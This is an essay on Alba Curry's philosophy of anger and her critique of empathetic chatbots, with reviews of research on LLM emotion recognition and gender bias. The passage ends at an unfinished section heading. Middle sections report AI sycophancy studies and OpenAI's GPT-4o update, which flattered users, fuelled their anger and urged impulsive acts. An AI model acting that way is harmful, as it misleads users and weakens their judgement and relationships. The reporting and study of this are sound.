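# Alba Curry on emotion, its norms and AI systems

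## What emotions do, and who is allowed to show them

Alba Curry is a philosopher at the University of Leeds who works on emotion, especially anger. She draws mostly on ancient Chinese and ancient Greek texts, which she reads alongside recent feminist philosophy. She studied in Glasgow and at Fudan University in Shanghai. According to Curry's CV (2023), she became a lecturer at Leeds in 2022, the year she finished a doctorate in comparative literature at the University of California, Riverside. She also works on projects with computer scientists, and her University of Leeds staff page, *Dr Alba Curry*, describes her usual part in them as "playing Socrates in a roomful of computer programmers and neuroscientists". One such project is PeNLP (pronounced "Penelope"), a collaboration with the MilaNLP group at Bocconi University in Milan. It aims to bring together the philosophy of emotions and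 natural language processing, according to a university news item, *Conversational AI's empathetic responses are 'deeply morally problematic', AHC philosopher argues*. Curry has also published as Alba Cercas Curry. Amanda Cercas Curry, a computer scientist and frequent co-author, is a different person.

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field of computing that deals with human language. Its best-known products are large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, which engineers train on large amounts of text to produce replies to prompts. Researchers in the field also work on emotion analysis, which means detecting or predicting emotions from text, usually by choosing a label from a fixed list. A label such as "anger" is of limited use without an account of what anger is and when a person is right to feel it. Curry was already working on those questions before she turned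 to language models.

### What an emotion is for

Her doctoral thesis, Cercas Curry (2022), *An Apologia for Anger With Reference to Early China and Ancient Greece*, starts from the point that emotions have objects. People are afraid of something, or jealous of losing someone to a rival. It makes sense to ask a person to justify her anger, but not her stomach ache. Curry therefore rejects "feeling theories", which define an emotion as a person's awareness of changes in her own body. William James, their most famous defender, held that we are sad because we cry. Another problem for these theories is that some emotions, such as contempt, do not seem to have a characteristic feeling.

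Curry also does not accept the strongest form of the rival view, on which being afraid is simply judging that something is dangerous. She objects that judgments alone do not seem to be enough for an emotion, and that the theory has trouble explaining the grip emotions have on people and how animals could have them. She does not choose among the remaining theories. Her arguments need only the weaker idea that an emotion presents its object as, for example, dangerous, lost or unjust, and so can be right or wrong about it.

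*Computer says "No"* (Curry and Cercas Curry, 2022) argues against chatbots that respond with empathy. It divides the functions of emotions into two kinds. The first is epistemic, or concerned with knowledge. A person can learn from her own emotion what she values and how she sees the world, and other people can learn the same about her. Onlookers can also learn what everyone involved values by watching how they respond to one another.

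Grief shows all three. Someone may discover how much she valued something only when she grieves its loss, and her friends and family may discover it then too. An observer who sees whether the family accepts or discourages her grief also learns something about the family's social norms for grieving.

The second kind of work is conative, meaning that emotions move people to act and affect how they act. Suppose a woman deserves a promotion, but her manager passes her over because of her gender. Anger at this presents the decision as an injustice and also moves someone to write a letter of complaint or go to human resources.

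People call anger a "negative" emotion, along with contempt, shame, envy and guilt. Curry and Cercas Curry point out that "negative" here means only that these emotions hurt, so people tend to avoid them, and not that they are bad to have. A world without injustice would be ideal, but if injustice remained, losing the capacity to notice and fight it would make the world worse than it is now.

### Four ways to criticise an emotion

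Some emotions are still open to criticism. Curry distinguishes four grounds on which people criticise emotions, first in the thesis and then, in almost the same words, in the paper on chatbots.

- **Unfitting.** The emotion gets the world wrong, as when someone feels fear where there is no danger.
- **Unreasonable.** The person has no good grounds for it. Someone might dread tsunamis because she believes that they cause genetic mutations.
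- **Imprudent.** The emotion is bad for the person who has it. Anger at a gunman may get her killed.
- **Morally objectionable.** The emotion presents its object in an unacceptable way. Schadenfreude presents another person's pain as something to laugh at.

An emotion can pass one of these tests and fail another. The fear of tsunamis is fitting, because tsunamis are very dangerous, but it is still unreasonable. Anger at the gunman may be fitting and reasonable, given what he is doing, but still be a mistake to show. Pleasant emotions can be criticised in the same ways. A man's pride in his nephew's excellent maths result is unfitting if the nephew cheated.

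Prudence is somewhat different because it depends so heavily on other people. Curry's example in the thesis is a new minister at the court of a bloodthirsty tyrant. The minister's anger may fit the tyrant's conduct exactly, but the tyrant may kill him for it. A neighbouring king with an army could safely show the same anger. So two people can see the same wrong equally clearly and face very different risks if they show their anger.

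Curry calls anger "appropriate" when the people around the angry person, or the author of a text, approve of it. She avoids the more usual phrase "moral anger" to keep the social dynamics in view. Much of her work on anger is about the gap between approval and fit.

### Anger as a sign of failed institutions

In her thesis, Curry defends anger. Her central claim is that anger is often more than a personal matter and can be a sign that an institution such as the justice system has broken down. If her cat dies, she will grieve, but she does not expect anyone else to grieve for it. If she comes to believe that a nosy neighbour killed the cat, her grief can turn into anger, which involves a claim on everybody, because what the neighbour did would be wrong whoever owned the cat. This is also why anger at a stranger who bumps into you fades once he apologises, since there was no wrong to be angry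 about. Contempt also involves a moral claim, but about a person's whole character, whereas anger is about something the person did.

So a ruler who silences angry people loses information. Curry finds a version of this thought in Aristotle, even though Aristotle defines anger as a painful desire for revenge after a slight. In the *Politics* he attributes the fall of the tyrants who ruled Athens in the sixth century BCE to anger at their insolence, and he advises tyrants who want to stay in power to stop insulting people. On Curry's reading, Aristotle puts the burden on the ruler, who ought to learn what makes citizens angry and avoid doing it, rather than asking citizens to be less angry. His concern in these passages is the stability of the regime, and a tyrant can use the information as well as a reformer can.

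Curry herself raises a harder problem. People get angry when someone breaks a rule they already accept, and the rule may be a bad one. She imagines a man in a patriarchal society who is angry because a woman has contradicted him about abortion. By his society's standards, she has overstepped her role and his anger is fitting. Curry calls this "tradition policing" and asks whether anger can ever produce new values. She answers that it can when it comes from below, from people whom the existing rules serve badly. But she concedes in her conclusion that political anger in her ancient sources mostly polices tradition. The sources support the claim that anger reveals a society's values much more strongly than the claim that anger can correct them.

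### Whether anger is a wish for payback

The best-known modern opponent of anger is the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum. In *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016), she argues that the concept of anger includes the thought that it would be good if the wrongdoer suffered in some way. She considers this thought a mistake because the suffering repairs nothing. In her view, it makes sense only to people who are really concerned with their status relative to the wrongdoer, and they should not care so much about that. Nussbaum allows one exception, "Transition-Anger", which consists only of the thought that something is outrageous and somebody should do something about it.

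Curry replies that Nussbaum treats Aristotle's definition of anger as universal, though it suited a society where men had to defend their honour constantly. Early Chinese writers use the word *nu*, which corresponds closely to the English "anger", for a reaction to a perceived wrong. A king in these texts who feels slighted and wants to kill the offender has what Curry calls self-regarding anger. Another king, who goes to war because a neighbouring ruler is mistreating his own people, has other-regarding anger. He wants the mistreatment to stop, and he need not care about his status or want revenge. If anger by definition included a desire for payback, people like the second king would not be angry at all, which Curry considers "too big a bullet to bite". Her own definition requires a perceived wrong and a desire for change, which may or may not be a desire for revenge.

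One clear case of anger without payback would refute the claim that payback is part of the concept of anger, but the second king may not be a clear case. Nussbaum could say that he has Transition-Anger and that the dispute is about a word. Curry grants that the two kinds of anger may be the same, but replies that the Chinese writers treat other-regarding anger as something ordinary people have without long moral training. She adds that Transition-Anger lacks the personal motivation of real anger, which she describes as the thought that I have been wronged and need to make it right.

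Those two points are hard to reconcile, because a person who is angry for others need not think that *she* has been wronged. Only the second half of the thought, that she must do something about it herself, still applies. That is still a real difference from Nussbaum's "somebody ought to", though it may be smaller than Curry's language suggests.

### Angry women in China and Greece

The richest evidence about other-regarding anger comes from *Taking the Warp for the Weft* (2022), an article Curry wrote with Lisa Raphals, who had supervised her thesis. They study the *Lienüzhuan*, or *Biographies of Exemplary Women*, a collection of 125 lives that scholars attribute to Liu Xiang, a Chinese writer of the first century BCE. Twenty-eight of the stories mention anger explicitly. The portraits are idealised, so they are good evidence of how educated readers thought women should behave, but not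 of how women actually behaved.

In one story, whenever Juan Buyi, a governor of the capital, came home, his mother asked how many convictions he had overturned and how many people he had saved from execution. She smiled, ate and talked happily if there were many, but became angry and refused her food if there were none. Her son became a strict but not cruel official, and the story's closing commentary credits her with teaching through benevolence. Curry and Raphals call this didactic anger, meaning anger expressed deliberately to teach.

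The mother of the philosopher Mencius earns praise for the opposite, "teaching without anger". Yet when the young Mencius neglected his studies, she slashed her own weaving with a knife, which terrified him into working. Curry and Raphals explain the apparent conflict partly by noting that the praise comes at the end of her story, when she is an elderly widow and he is a grown man she no longer has the standing to scold. The stakes also differ, since Juan Buyi's decisions could kill people, while the young Mencius was harming only his own future. Curry and Raphals leave open whether she was really angry at the loom or acting.

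Wives were in a weaker position. When Wang Zhang, a poor student, fell ill, wept and said his farewells, his wife snorted at him angrily for giving up, and he recovered and rose to high office. Later she warned him, without anger, not to oppose a powerful patron. He dismissed the warning, saying that women knew nothing of court affairs, and he died in prison. Even so, a wife in these stories could show anger to her husband, which no minister could safely do to a ruler.

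The stories approve of these women only because they are all angry for someone else's good. Women who are angry on their own account appear in the chapters on vice, where they poison rivals and bring down families. In one story, by contrast, a duke whose arrows will not pierce the target wants to execute the bow maker. The bow maker's wife explains that the bow is excellent and that the duke cannot shoot, and he drops the matter. Curry and Raphals observe that nobody in the collection tries to reason with an angry woman in this way, and that inappropriate anger counts against a woman's character but not against a man's. The stories therefore support Curry's argument against Nussbaum that anger need not aim at payback, but they also record a double standard, in which society excused men whose anger did aim at payback.

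Curry writes in the thesis that the ideal Chinese woman could be angry but the ideal Greek woman could not. Among Homer's heroes, who is angry matters as much as why. Agamemnon displays anger to assert his authority as king, and the goddess Athena rouses the anger of Telemachus, the son of Odysseus, to make him take charge of his household. When his mother Penelope finds out that her maid Eurykleia has hidden his departure from her, Eurykleia seems to expect a hero's reaction and invites her to strike with "the pitiless bronze". Penelope instead stops crying and prays. When one of her suitors hits a beggar (Odysseus in disguise), she curses the suitor and calls him hateful. Curry takes this to be hatred, which let a woman condemn a wrong without taking on the man's job of avenging it.

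Women in the *Odyssey* could also appeal to *nemesis*, a kind of indignation at a breach of shared norms. Penelope puts off her suitors by saying that local women would blame her if her father-in-law had no shroud, and the suitors accept this. Such an appeal can prevent an offence, but once someone has committed one, it is up to a man to act.

Clytemnestra is the opposite case. In Aeschylus's trilogy the *Oresteia*, she kills her husband Agamemnon, who had sacrificed their daughter. Curry notes that Aeschylus readily calls men angry but never describes Clytemnestra that way. Other characters compare her to animals and monsters. Curry hypothesizes that Aeschylus avoided the word "anger" because it would have conceded that she had a grievance, which comparing her to a monster does not.

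This is an argument from silence, and Curry overstates it in her thesis when she says that neither woman is ever called angry. In a passage she quotes, Telemachus tells Penelope that he cannot complain of her anger, and the Greek verb comes from *cholos*, the most common Homeric word for anger. The *nemesis* in that line is the blame he declines to give her. Curry also leaves out Medea, the most famous angry woman on the Greek stage, partly for reasons of length. Her evidence suggests that Greek authors were much more reluctant to call women angry than men, but not that they never did so.

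### Anger and social worth

Curry's modern case is the singer Taylor Swift. *I'm Fine with My Spite* (2024), a chapter Curry wrote with Amanda Cercas Curry, places Swift in a long tradition of "mad women". According to the abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, Swift is soft-spoken, poised and the picture of American femininity, and she does nothing better than revenge. Her spite departs from the good behaviour people expect of a woman. It also differs from the anger of Juan Buyi's mother. Swift sings about wrongs done to herself and would like to get even, so her anger cannot be defended as being for the benefit of others.

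Gender is only one of the things that determine whose anger other people take seriously. In *Seeing Race, Feeling Bias*, a study of how AI models assign emotions to people of different races, Kamruzzaman, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2025) describe anger as perceiving an injustice towards oneself or something one values, so an angry person implicitly claims to deserve better. They argue that others accept the anger as valid only when that claim matches the worth society has assigned to the person. They contrast Serena Williams's outburst in the 2018 US Open final, which became a controversy about her, with John McEnroe's regular tantrums and smashed rackets, which audiences found entertaining. Two players from different eras cannot prove a general rule, and the team offer the comparison as an illustration.

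They add that opposite stereotypes can each discredit people's emotions. If people expect Black women to be angry, they can attribute a Black woman's complaint to her temperament and ignore its content. If they expect Asian people to be obedient and never angry, they may not notice an Asian person's complaint at all. Kamruzzaman and colleagues describe emotional stereotypes, which are generalisations about what members of a social group feel, as foundational to affective injustice.

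Affective injustice is a wrong done to people with respect to their emotions. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan used the term in 2018 to describe a conflict faced by victims of oppression. They often have every reason to be angry, but showing it often makes their situation worse, so they must choose between responding as the injustice deserves and protecting themselves. In Curry's terms, their anger is fitting but imprudent, like anger at the gunman, except that here ordinary people's reactions make it imprudent. Alfred Archer and Georgina Mills (2019) examined what such a person must do to comply when others ask her to calm down. She can turn her attention away from the injustice, or she can hold the anger in, which does her some harm.

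## Why Curry argues against chatbots that respond with empathy

Suppose a nurse tells a chatbot that her supervisor blamed her for someone else's mistake. She has an emotion, anger, and expresses it in what she writes. If the chatbot replies that she must be furious, it attributes an emotion to her. If it then suggests a few deep breaths, or tells her that she is right and should complain, it regulates her anger by soothing or amplifying it.

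Having, expressing, attributing and regulating an emotion are different things, and each can happen without the others. An actor can express grief he does not have. A doctor can see that a patient is panicking and stay calm herself, and a tactless remark can make someone angrier even if the speaker never noticed the anger. When a chatbot writes "I'm so sorry to hear that", it uses the words people use to express sympathy, but whether it has any is a separate question. In *Computer says "No"*, Curry and Cercas Curry object mainly to chatbots that regulate emotions, but their argument starts from what it takes to have and recognise an emotion.

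### The argument, step by step

The engineers Curry and Cercas Curry criticise wanted to build chatbots that people would like and keep talking to, and saw empathy as a way to do that. In one definition from this literature, empathy is a feeling by which one person understands and shares another's experiences and emotions. By that definition, a chatbot can reply with empathy only if it can both identify the user's emotion and feel it. Curry and Cercas Curry say that no AI system can do either. They grant that people often misread one another's emotions, but people do have the ability to recognise them, and Curry and Cercas Curry think this ability builds partly on having emotions of one's own.

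The rest of the argument does not depend on this, because they go on to assume that a chatbot can identify emotions correctly. They object to how it then responds. Their main example is a 2022 paper by Svikhnushina and colleagues, who classified the questions people ask in conversation by their effect on the other person's emotions, such as amplifying pride or calming anger, and proposed that chatbots could ask such questions too. Sometimes this is harmless, as when a chatbot makes a man prouder of his fishing. But amplifying an emotion is a mistake when the emotion is unfitting or open to the other criticisms Curry distinguishes. For example, an uncle may be proud of his nephew's excellent maths result when the nephew cheated. A friend who knew about the cheating would not congratulate the uncle, but a chatbot would probably be told only about the result.

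Knowing the facts is still not enough, because a good friend also considers the other person's character. If he finds it hard to stand up for himself, she may encourage his anger so that he fights back. If he tends to be arrogant, she may play down his pride even when he has earned it. Two people could therefore send a chatbot the same message and need opposite replies. To choose well, the chatbot would have to know the user's character and have a view about which character traits are good.

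Curry and Cercas Curry argue that chatbots have no sound system of values for making this choice. Their designers instead rely on a simple rule of amplifying pleasant emotions and soothing painful ones. The rule ignores whether someone has reason to be upset, so a chatbot following it would calm the woman passed over for promotion as readily as a driver stuck in traffic. Curry and Cercas Curry call such a device an "emotional pacifier". They fear that it would leave people with a narrow kind of happiness, defined only as the absence of negative emotions.

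They also argue that when a reasonable person responds to someone with empathy, the response is evidence that the other person's feelings matter. A chatbot only performs empathy, so it gives a false sense that somebody has taken those feelings seriously. They further object that nobody can hold a chatbot accountable for wrongly soothing or inflaming someone, whereas a person who does so is morally responsible for the consequences. They conclude that emotion regulation "has no place in conversational AI".

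Curry and Cercas Curry also warn engineers against thinking too highly of empathy in general, and cite three critics. The philosopher Jesse Prinz argues that empathy is easy to manipulate, for example in a trial, and that people feel more of it for those they see as belonging to their own race. The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks it clouds moral judgement and recommends a more distanced "rational compassion". Fritz Breithaupt, a literary scholar, argues that extreme cruelty often requires a great deal of empathy, since a torturer has to know what hurts. The paper's main argument does not depend on these criticisms. Bloom's view would even allow for a chatbot that helped people compassionately without pretending to share their feelings, a possibility Curry and Cercas Curry mention but do not assess.

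In a closing section on limitations, they allow that validating a user's emotions may be helpful in psychotherapy or education. This concedes more than it seems to, because a therapy chatbot understands its users no better than any other chatbot does and is no more accountable. If it may still validate emotions because doing so helps, then the lack of understanding cannot rule out emotion regulation in every setting. It is a risk to weigh against the benefits, and the argument is strongest against chatbots that soothe people to keep them talking.

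### Happiness in "Under Old Earth"

In *Dreary useless centuries of happiness*, Curry (2022) develops the worry about happiness through "Under Old Earth", a 1966 science fiction story by Cordwainer Smith, the pseudonym of the political scientist Paul Linebarger. In the story's far future, rulers called the Instrumentality calm and drug any citizen they find sad. One of them, Lord Sto Odin, doubts that people are really happy. A colleague answers that the rulers know they are, because they look into people's brains with telepathy and scanners. Sto Odin travels to a lawless underground region, where he meets Santuna. She had wanted to die, and on the surface she made herself look happy whenever she thought a monitor might be scanning her. She later helps bring disease, risk and misery back into human life.

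Curry finds two mistakes in the Instrumentality's policy. Its technology does not reveal whether people are happy, and its rulers pursue the wrong kind of happiness. They aim at pleasant feelings, but Sto Odin cares about something closer to what the Greeks called *eudaimonia*, a life that goes well as a whole, which includes grief and anger. A better scanner would correct only the first mistake. Because Smith decided how Santuna would feel, the story cannot show that real people would suffer if technology removed their painful emotions. It does make clear why accurate emotion recognition would not settle what to do with the results.

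The article also discusses Rosalind Picard, the computer scientist who founded affective computing in 1995. Curry says it would be unfair to equate Picard's vision with the Instrumentality's. Picard wanted computers to notice when users were frustrated, especially by something the computer could change. A computer that fixes the problem ends the frustration by removing its cause, and Curry's argument gives no reason to object to that.

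Sto Odin's two robots, Flavius and Livius, raise the question of who has emotions. Their brains carry the imprinted experience of dead men. Livius says that robots know the names of grief, fear and fury "but not the feelings themselves". Yet Flavius says that he feels the tug of adventure and, near the end, that he is becoming afraid. Sto Odin tells them not to worry about danger, which would make little sense if they could not worry. In this society, apparent emotions largely determine whose interests count. Curry suggests that the robots' low status reflects humans' political decision to remain masters more than any fact about robots.

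She then asks when a system that could truly interact with people emotionally should have the same rights as they do, and says the story does not answer this satisfactorily. She also asks how we can be so sure that robots have no emotions, since we lack immediate, objective access even to our own. This doubt is in tension with *Computer says "No"*, which denies that AI systems feel anything. She could consistently be confident that the chatbots of 2022 feel nothing and unsure about robots in principle, but then the denial needs an argument, and the paper hardly gives one.

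### Recognising an emotion without feeling it

The example of the calm doctor suggests that one can recognise panic without sharing it. Psychologists sometimes call this ability "cognitive empathy", and language models now do well on tests of it. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five such tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker must choose whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The models averaged 81 percent across the tests, compared with 56 percent for the people in the original validation studies.

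Three of the tests are about managing emotions, and their scores are less directly relevant to Curry's argument than they seem. One item is about what you would think if you had finished an important project and your boss complained that you had neglected your other work. The scoring rewards strategies such as acceptance and penalises blaming others, so you would score well for thinking that bosses are never fully satisfied, and badly for thinking that yours is always unfair and that you should consider quitting. But the boss may in fact always be unfair. A high score shows that a model knows the advice psychologists usually give, and Curry's complaint is partly about advice that soothes anger regardless of whether it is justified.

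In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had it write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, then recorded its internal activity as it processed the stories and extracted a characteristic pattern for each emotion. In one test, a user cheerfully says she has taken the painkiller Tylenol and feels great. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the pattern for "terrified" grew stronger, although the user expressed no fear. The model was responding to the danger as well as her mood. In Curry's terms, it had some of the information needed to see that her cheerfulness was unfitting.

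The patterns also affect behaviour, which the team showed by artificially strengthening or weakening them, a technique called steering. Anthropic therefore uses the term "functional emotions". But its plain-language summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, adds that none of this shows whether models feel anything.

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) think that even "functional emotions" is too strong a term. When a person becomes afraid, her attention narrows, she decides faster and her body prepares to act. They argue that Claude's patterns change what it writes without reorganising how it processes information in this way, and that the model therefore represents emotion concepts but does not have emotions. They would be ready to call a machine's emotion-like states emotions if those states produced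 a lasting reorganisation of this kind, even without a body or conscious feeling.

This evidence makes it hard to argue that AI systems cannot identify emotions. It does not settle whether they can share them, but Curry and Cercas Curry's argument depends little on that. Even if a chatbot felt the uncle's pride as keenly as he did, it would still lack the information that his nephew had cheated.

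### Soothing, inflaming and staying neutral

The evidence on judgement supports Curry and Cercas Curry much more strongly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter users and agree with them too readily. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong. The eleven models they tested cleared the writer of fault in 51 percent of cases on average.

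They also had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Compared with people who talked to a non-sycophantic version, those who talked to a sycophantic one came away more convinced that they were right and about 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They rated its answers more highly and were more inclined to use it again. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often, whereas a friend who knew both sides could have offered that person's perspective. A later version in *Science*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), adds a third experiment and reports that even a single conversation reduced people's willingness to take responsibility.

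By then, OpenAI had run into the same problem. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. One likely cause was that the company had started to use people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training.

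Curry and Cercas Curry expected chatbots to calm people down, but this one often made them angrier. Their underlying point holds up better. A system trained partly on what users like will soothe one person and inflame another without having to consider whether either person's emotion is justified.

It does not follow that a chatbot should avoid responding to emotions, or that it could. Curry and Cercas Curry say that if a chatbot tries to be empathetic and fails, nothing of ethical consequence happens, because the user does not engage as intended. But if the chatbot answers the nurse with a numbered list of complaint procedures, she may take this as a sign that she is right to be angry, or that her anger does not matter. Cheng and colleagues similarly say that when someone states a view and asks what to do, practical suggestions that never question the view can implicitly endorse it. A flat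 reply can therefore regulate emotion too, so designers still have to decide how chatbots should respond to emotions, even if they make them colder.

One clear advantage of colder chatbots is accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, retrained five models to write more warmly and asked them factual and medical questions. The warm versions were about 7 percentage points more likely to answer wrongly, and the gap grew to about 12 points when the user expressed sadness. Retraining two of the models to be cold either had little effect on their accuracy or improved it. The published version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), has a more cautious title, which is sensible because other ways of training for warmth might do less damage.

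Sofroniew and colleagues found that weakening the pattern for "loving" in Claude made it less sycophantic but harsher. They gave it a message from a user who believed that his paintings predicted disasters and was now scared to paint them. With the pattern unchanged, Claude disagreed politely, explained how coincidences mislead people and said that the fear was worth addressing. With the pattern strengthened, Claude told him not to fear his gift, and with it weakened, Claude rejected the belief more bluntly. The first reply was the best of the three because it took the man's fear seriously without endorsing the belief behind it, which is roughly what Curry would want from a friend.

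### Who answers for the chatbot

Curry and Cercas Curry are right that a chatbot cannot take responsibility, but neither can a car with faulty brakes, and we hold its manufacturer responsible. They leave open who is responsible for a chatbot. OpenAI gave a partial answer after the failed update. Its standard tests had looked good and users in a small trial had liked the new version, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, but later called this the wrong decision and wrote that interpreting user feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility".

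So the objection counts mainly against the maker. It still applies because a company is responsible in a different way from a friend. A friend decides how to respond to one person she knows, and that person can go back to her if she gets it wrong. In its first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that a single default personality could not suit them all. It promised better tests and more ways for users to adjust the chatbot's behaviour. Better tests can measure how a chatbot affects people on average, as Cheng's experiments did, but the company cannot use them to work out whether the nurse should complain to her hospital or let the matter go.

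### Therapy and companionship

The exception for psychotherapy has some support. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on such chatbots, finds stronger evidence for structured therapy programs than for companion chatbots, although the benefits it describes are short-term reductions in symptoms. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Flourish, a well-being app, among students at several institutions. Students with access to the app did better on positive emotions than the control group, and their loneliness fell more steeply over the semester. The app seemed to work mainly by supporting positive emotions rather than reducing negative ones, so it does not look much like a pacifier.

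Results for companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, are more mixed. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* links using AI for company with less loneliness among older adults in Guangzhou, especially those with few human connections. But among those who used it this way, the more emotionally dependent were lonelier. The researchers surveyed people only once, so they cannot tell which came first.

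Curry's account of what emotions do suggests a reason for caution even when chatbots reduce loneliness. Loneliness hurts, but it also makes a person aware that she lacks company and motivates her to look for some. A chatbot that relieved the pain could also remove that motivation. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) gives this worry some support. The researchers twice surveyed users of Character.AI, a popular companion service, about a year apart. They found that sustained companionship with chatbots predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. But only 439 of the 1,182 original participants completed the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically. They also did not assign anyone to use a companion, so people who were already losing touch with their friends may have been the ones who kept talking to a chatbot.

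## How language models assign emotions to women and men

A chatbot has to recognise that a nurse is angry rather than, say, sad before it can soothe her or encourage her to complain. Curry and Cercas Curry assumed for the sake of argument that chatbots could recognise emotions. Curry has since worked with computer scientists on experiments that test whether the emotion a model assigns to a person depends on who that person is, beginning with gender.

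### Turning emotions into labels

Researchers in emotion analysis usually collect texts such as tweets or film dialogue, ask annotators to label each one with an emotion, and use the labelled texts to train or test a program. Plaza-del-Arco, Curry and colleagues (2024), in *Emotion Analysis in NLP*, reviewed 154 such papers from 2014 to 2022. They chose mainly papers with more citations than the median, so the review describes the field's influential work.

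Most of these papers take their labels from the psychologist Paul Ekman, whose six basic emotions are anger, fear, sadness, joy, disgust and surprise. Others use Robert Plutchik's list, which adds trust and anticipation. A few place emotions on scales such as pleasantness and intensity. Fewer still examine how the person appraised the event, for instance who she thought was responsible for it. This last approach is the closest to Curry's own view that anger presents something as a wrong.

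The team found four gaps in the field, one of which is that it largely ignores demographic and cultural differences. A man of 60 and a man of 20 may see different emotions in the same text, but few papers report who wrote or labelled their data, and most that report this information don't use it. The team recommend keeping each annotator's label instead of merging the labels into one.

The categories also often do not suit the purpose. Guilt and loneliness both end up under sadness, although a counsellor would respond to them very differently. The choice of list also greatly affects how capable a model looks. In *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study, a Llama model picked the right word out of 135 only 15.2 percent of the time. When the researchers grouped the same words into six broad categories, its accuracy was 87.1 percent.

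Papers in the field also treat emotion "recognition", "detection", "classification" and "prediction" as synonyms. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues would reserve "prediction" for emotions that have not happened yet, such as a customer's growing frustration during a support chat.

Finally, researchers in NLP rarely work with other disciplines. They rely on Ekman's theory from the 1970s and overlook that emotions are directed at something, which is the starting point of Curry's thesis. The label "anger" does not record what someone is angry about, so it cannot help anyone decide whether the anger is fitting.

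### Anger for men, sadness for women

In *Angry Men, Sad Women* (2024), Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues asked whether models attribute different emotions to men and women in the same situation. They took the situations from ISEAR, a survey published in 1994 in which about 3,000 people in 37 countries described events that had made them feel anger, disgust, fear, guilt, joy, sadness or shame. After removing blank answers, the team had 7,586 events, such as "When I had a serious argument with a dear person".

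For each event, they gave a model a persona prompt telling it to answer as a man or as a woman, and asked for the main emotion that persona would feel. They used three wordings of the prompt and five models from 2023: GPT-4, Mistral-7b and three sizes of Llama 2. They discarded answers of more than one word, which left 212,936 of the 227,580 answers. The table shows how often the models assigned some of the most common emotions to each gender.

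| Emotion | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 13,173 | 7,042 |
| Frustration | 9,419 | 5,990 |
| Pride | 3,275 | 1,392 |
| Sadness | 6,886 | 10,635 |
| Fear | 10,604 | 12,589 |
| Joy | 4,415 | 6,520 |
| Disappointment | 5,567 | 6,441 |

The size of the gap varied a great deal between models. Llama2-70b assigned anger to men about five times as often as to women (3,270 times against 645). GPT-4 assigned it to men 1,607 times and to women 878 times, and Mistral-7b 3,109 and 2,608 times. The paper says the direction of the differences never changes from one model to another. That is true of every emotion in the table except guilt, which Llama2-13b assigned more often to men and Llama2-70b more often to women.

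Word choice may also partly explain some of the differences. GPT-4 gave "joy" more often to women, but it gave "happiness" to men 178 times and to women 66 times. Combining the counts for the two words narrows the gap but does not close it.

The team were most interested in the events where the models assigned anger to men. In 53 percent of these, the models assigned anger to women too. In the rest, they often assigned women sadness, fear, hurt or betrayal. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues argue that this change takes away the woman's agency. Someone who is angry, frustrated or disappointed thinks she was entitled to something better, and anger makes her want to do something about it. If she is sad, afraid or hurt, she sees herself as vulnerable, and the team describe sadness as "a cry for help".

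This argument applies Curry's account of what emotions do to a model's output. If a chatbot tells a woman passed over for promotion that she must be very sad, it describes the decision as a loss rather than an injustice, and a loss gives her no reason to go to human resources. The figures for disappointment do not fit the argument, because the team count it among the emotions that express agency, yet all five models assigned it more often to women.

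### Comparing the answers with what people reported

The models' answers might have reflected a real difference between men and women. To test this, the team compared the answers of one model, Llama2-13b, with the emotions that the survey's respondents had reported. This time the model had to choose from the survey's seven emotions.

They used two standard measures, recall and precision. Recall for anger is the share of events people had labelled "anger" that the model also labelled "anger". Precision is the share of the model's "anger" answers that were correct. A model that always answered "anger" would have perfect recall but very poor precision.

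When the model answered as a man, it predicted anger for 93% of the events that had made someone angry, compared with 49% when it answered as a woman (recall). Its predictions of anger were correct 51% of the time for men and 81% for women (precision).

The model made the opposite mistake with sadness. When it answered as a woman, it recognised 98 percent of the sad events (recall), but only 46 percent of its "sadness" answers were correct (precision). When it answered as a man, the figures were 88 and 85 percent. It recognised joy almost perfectly for both, so it mainly confused painful emotions with one another.

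The woman who described the argument with a dear person had felt angry. When the team asked Llama2-7b to explain its answers for this event, its answer as a woman was sadness, because the argument might have damaged the relationship. Only its answer as a man, anger, matched what she had felt, and the explanation it gave was that "my natural instinct would be to defend myself".

In other cases the emotion was the same and only the explanation differed. One respondent remembered feeling guilty when she was young because she thought she had committed a grave sin. Llama2-7b answered "guilt" for both genders, but its explanation as a woman was about not being the perfect daughter, sister or friend, while its explanation as a man was that the sin was showing emotions that were not "manly". The respondent had mentioned none of this. Such explanations show which ideas a model connects with each gender,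 but the model writes them on request, and they may not describe how it chose the label.

### Do the errors show stereotyping?

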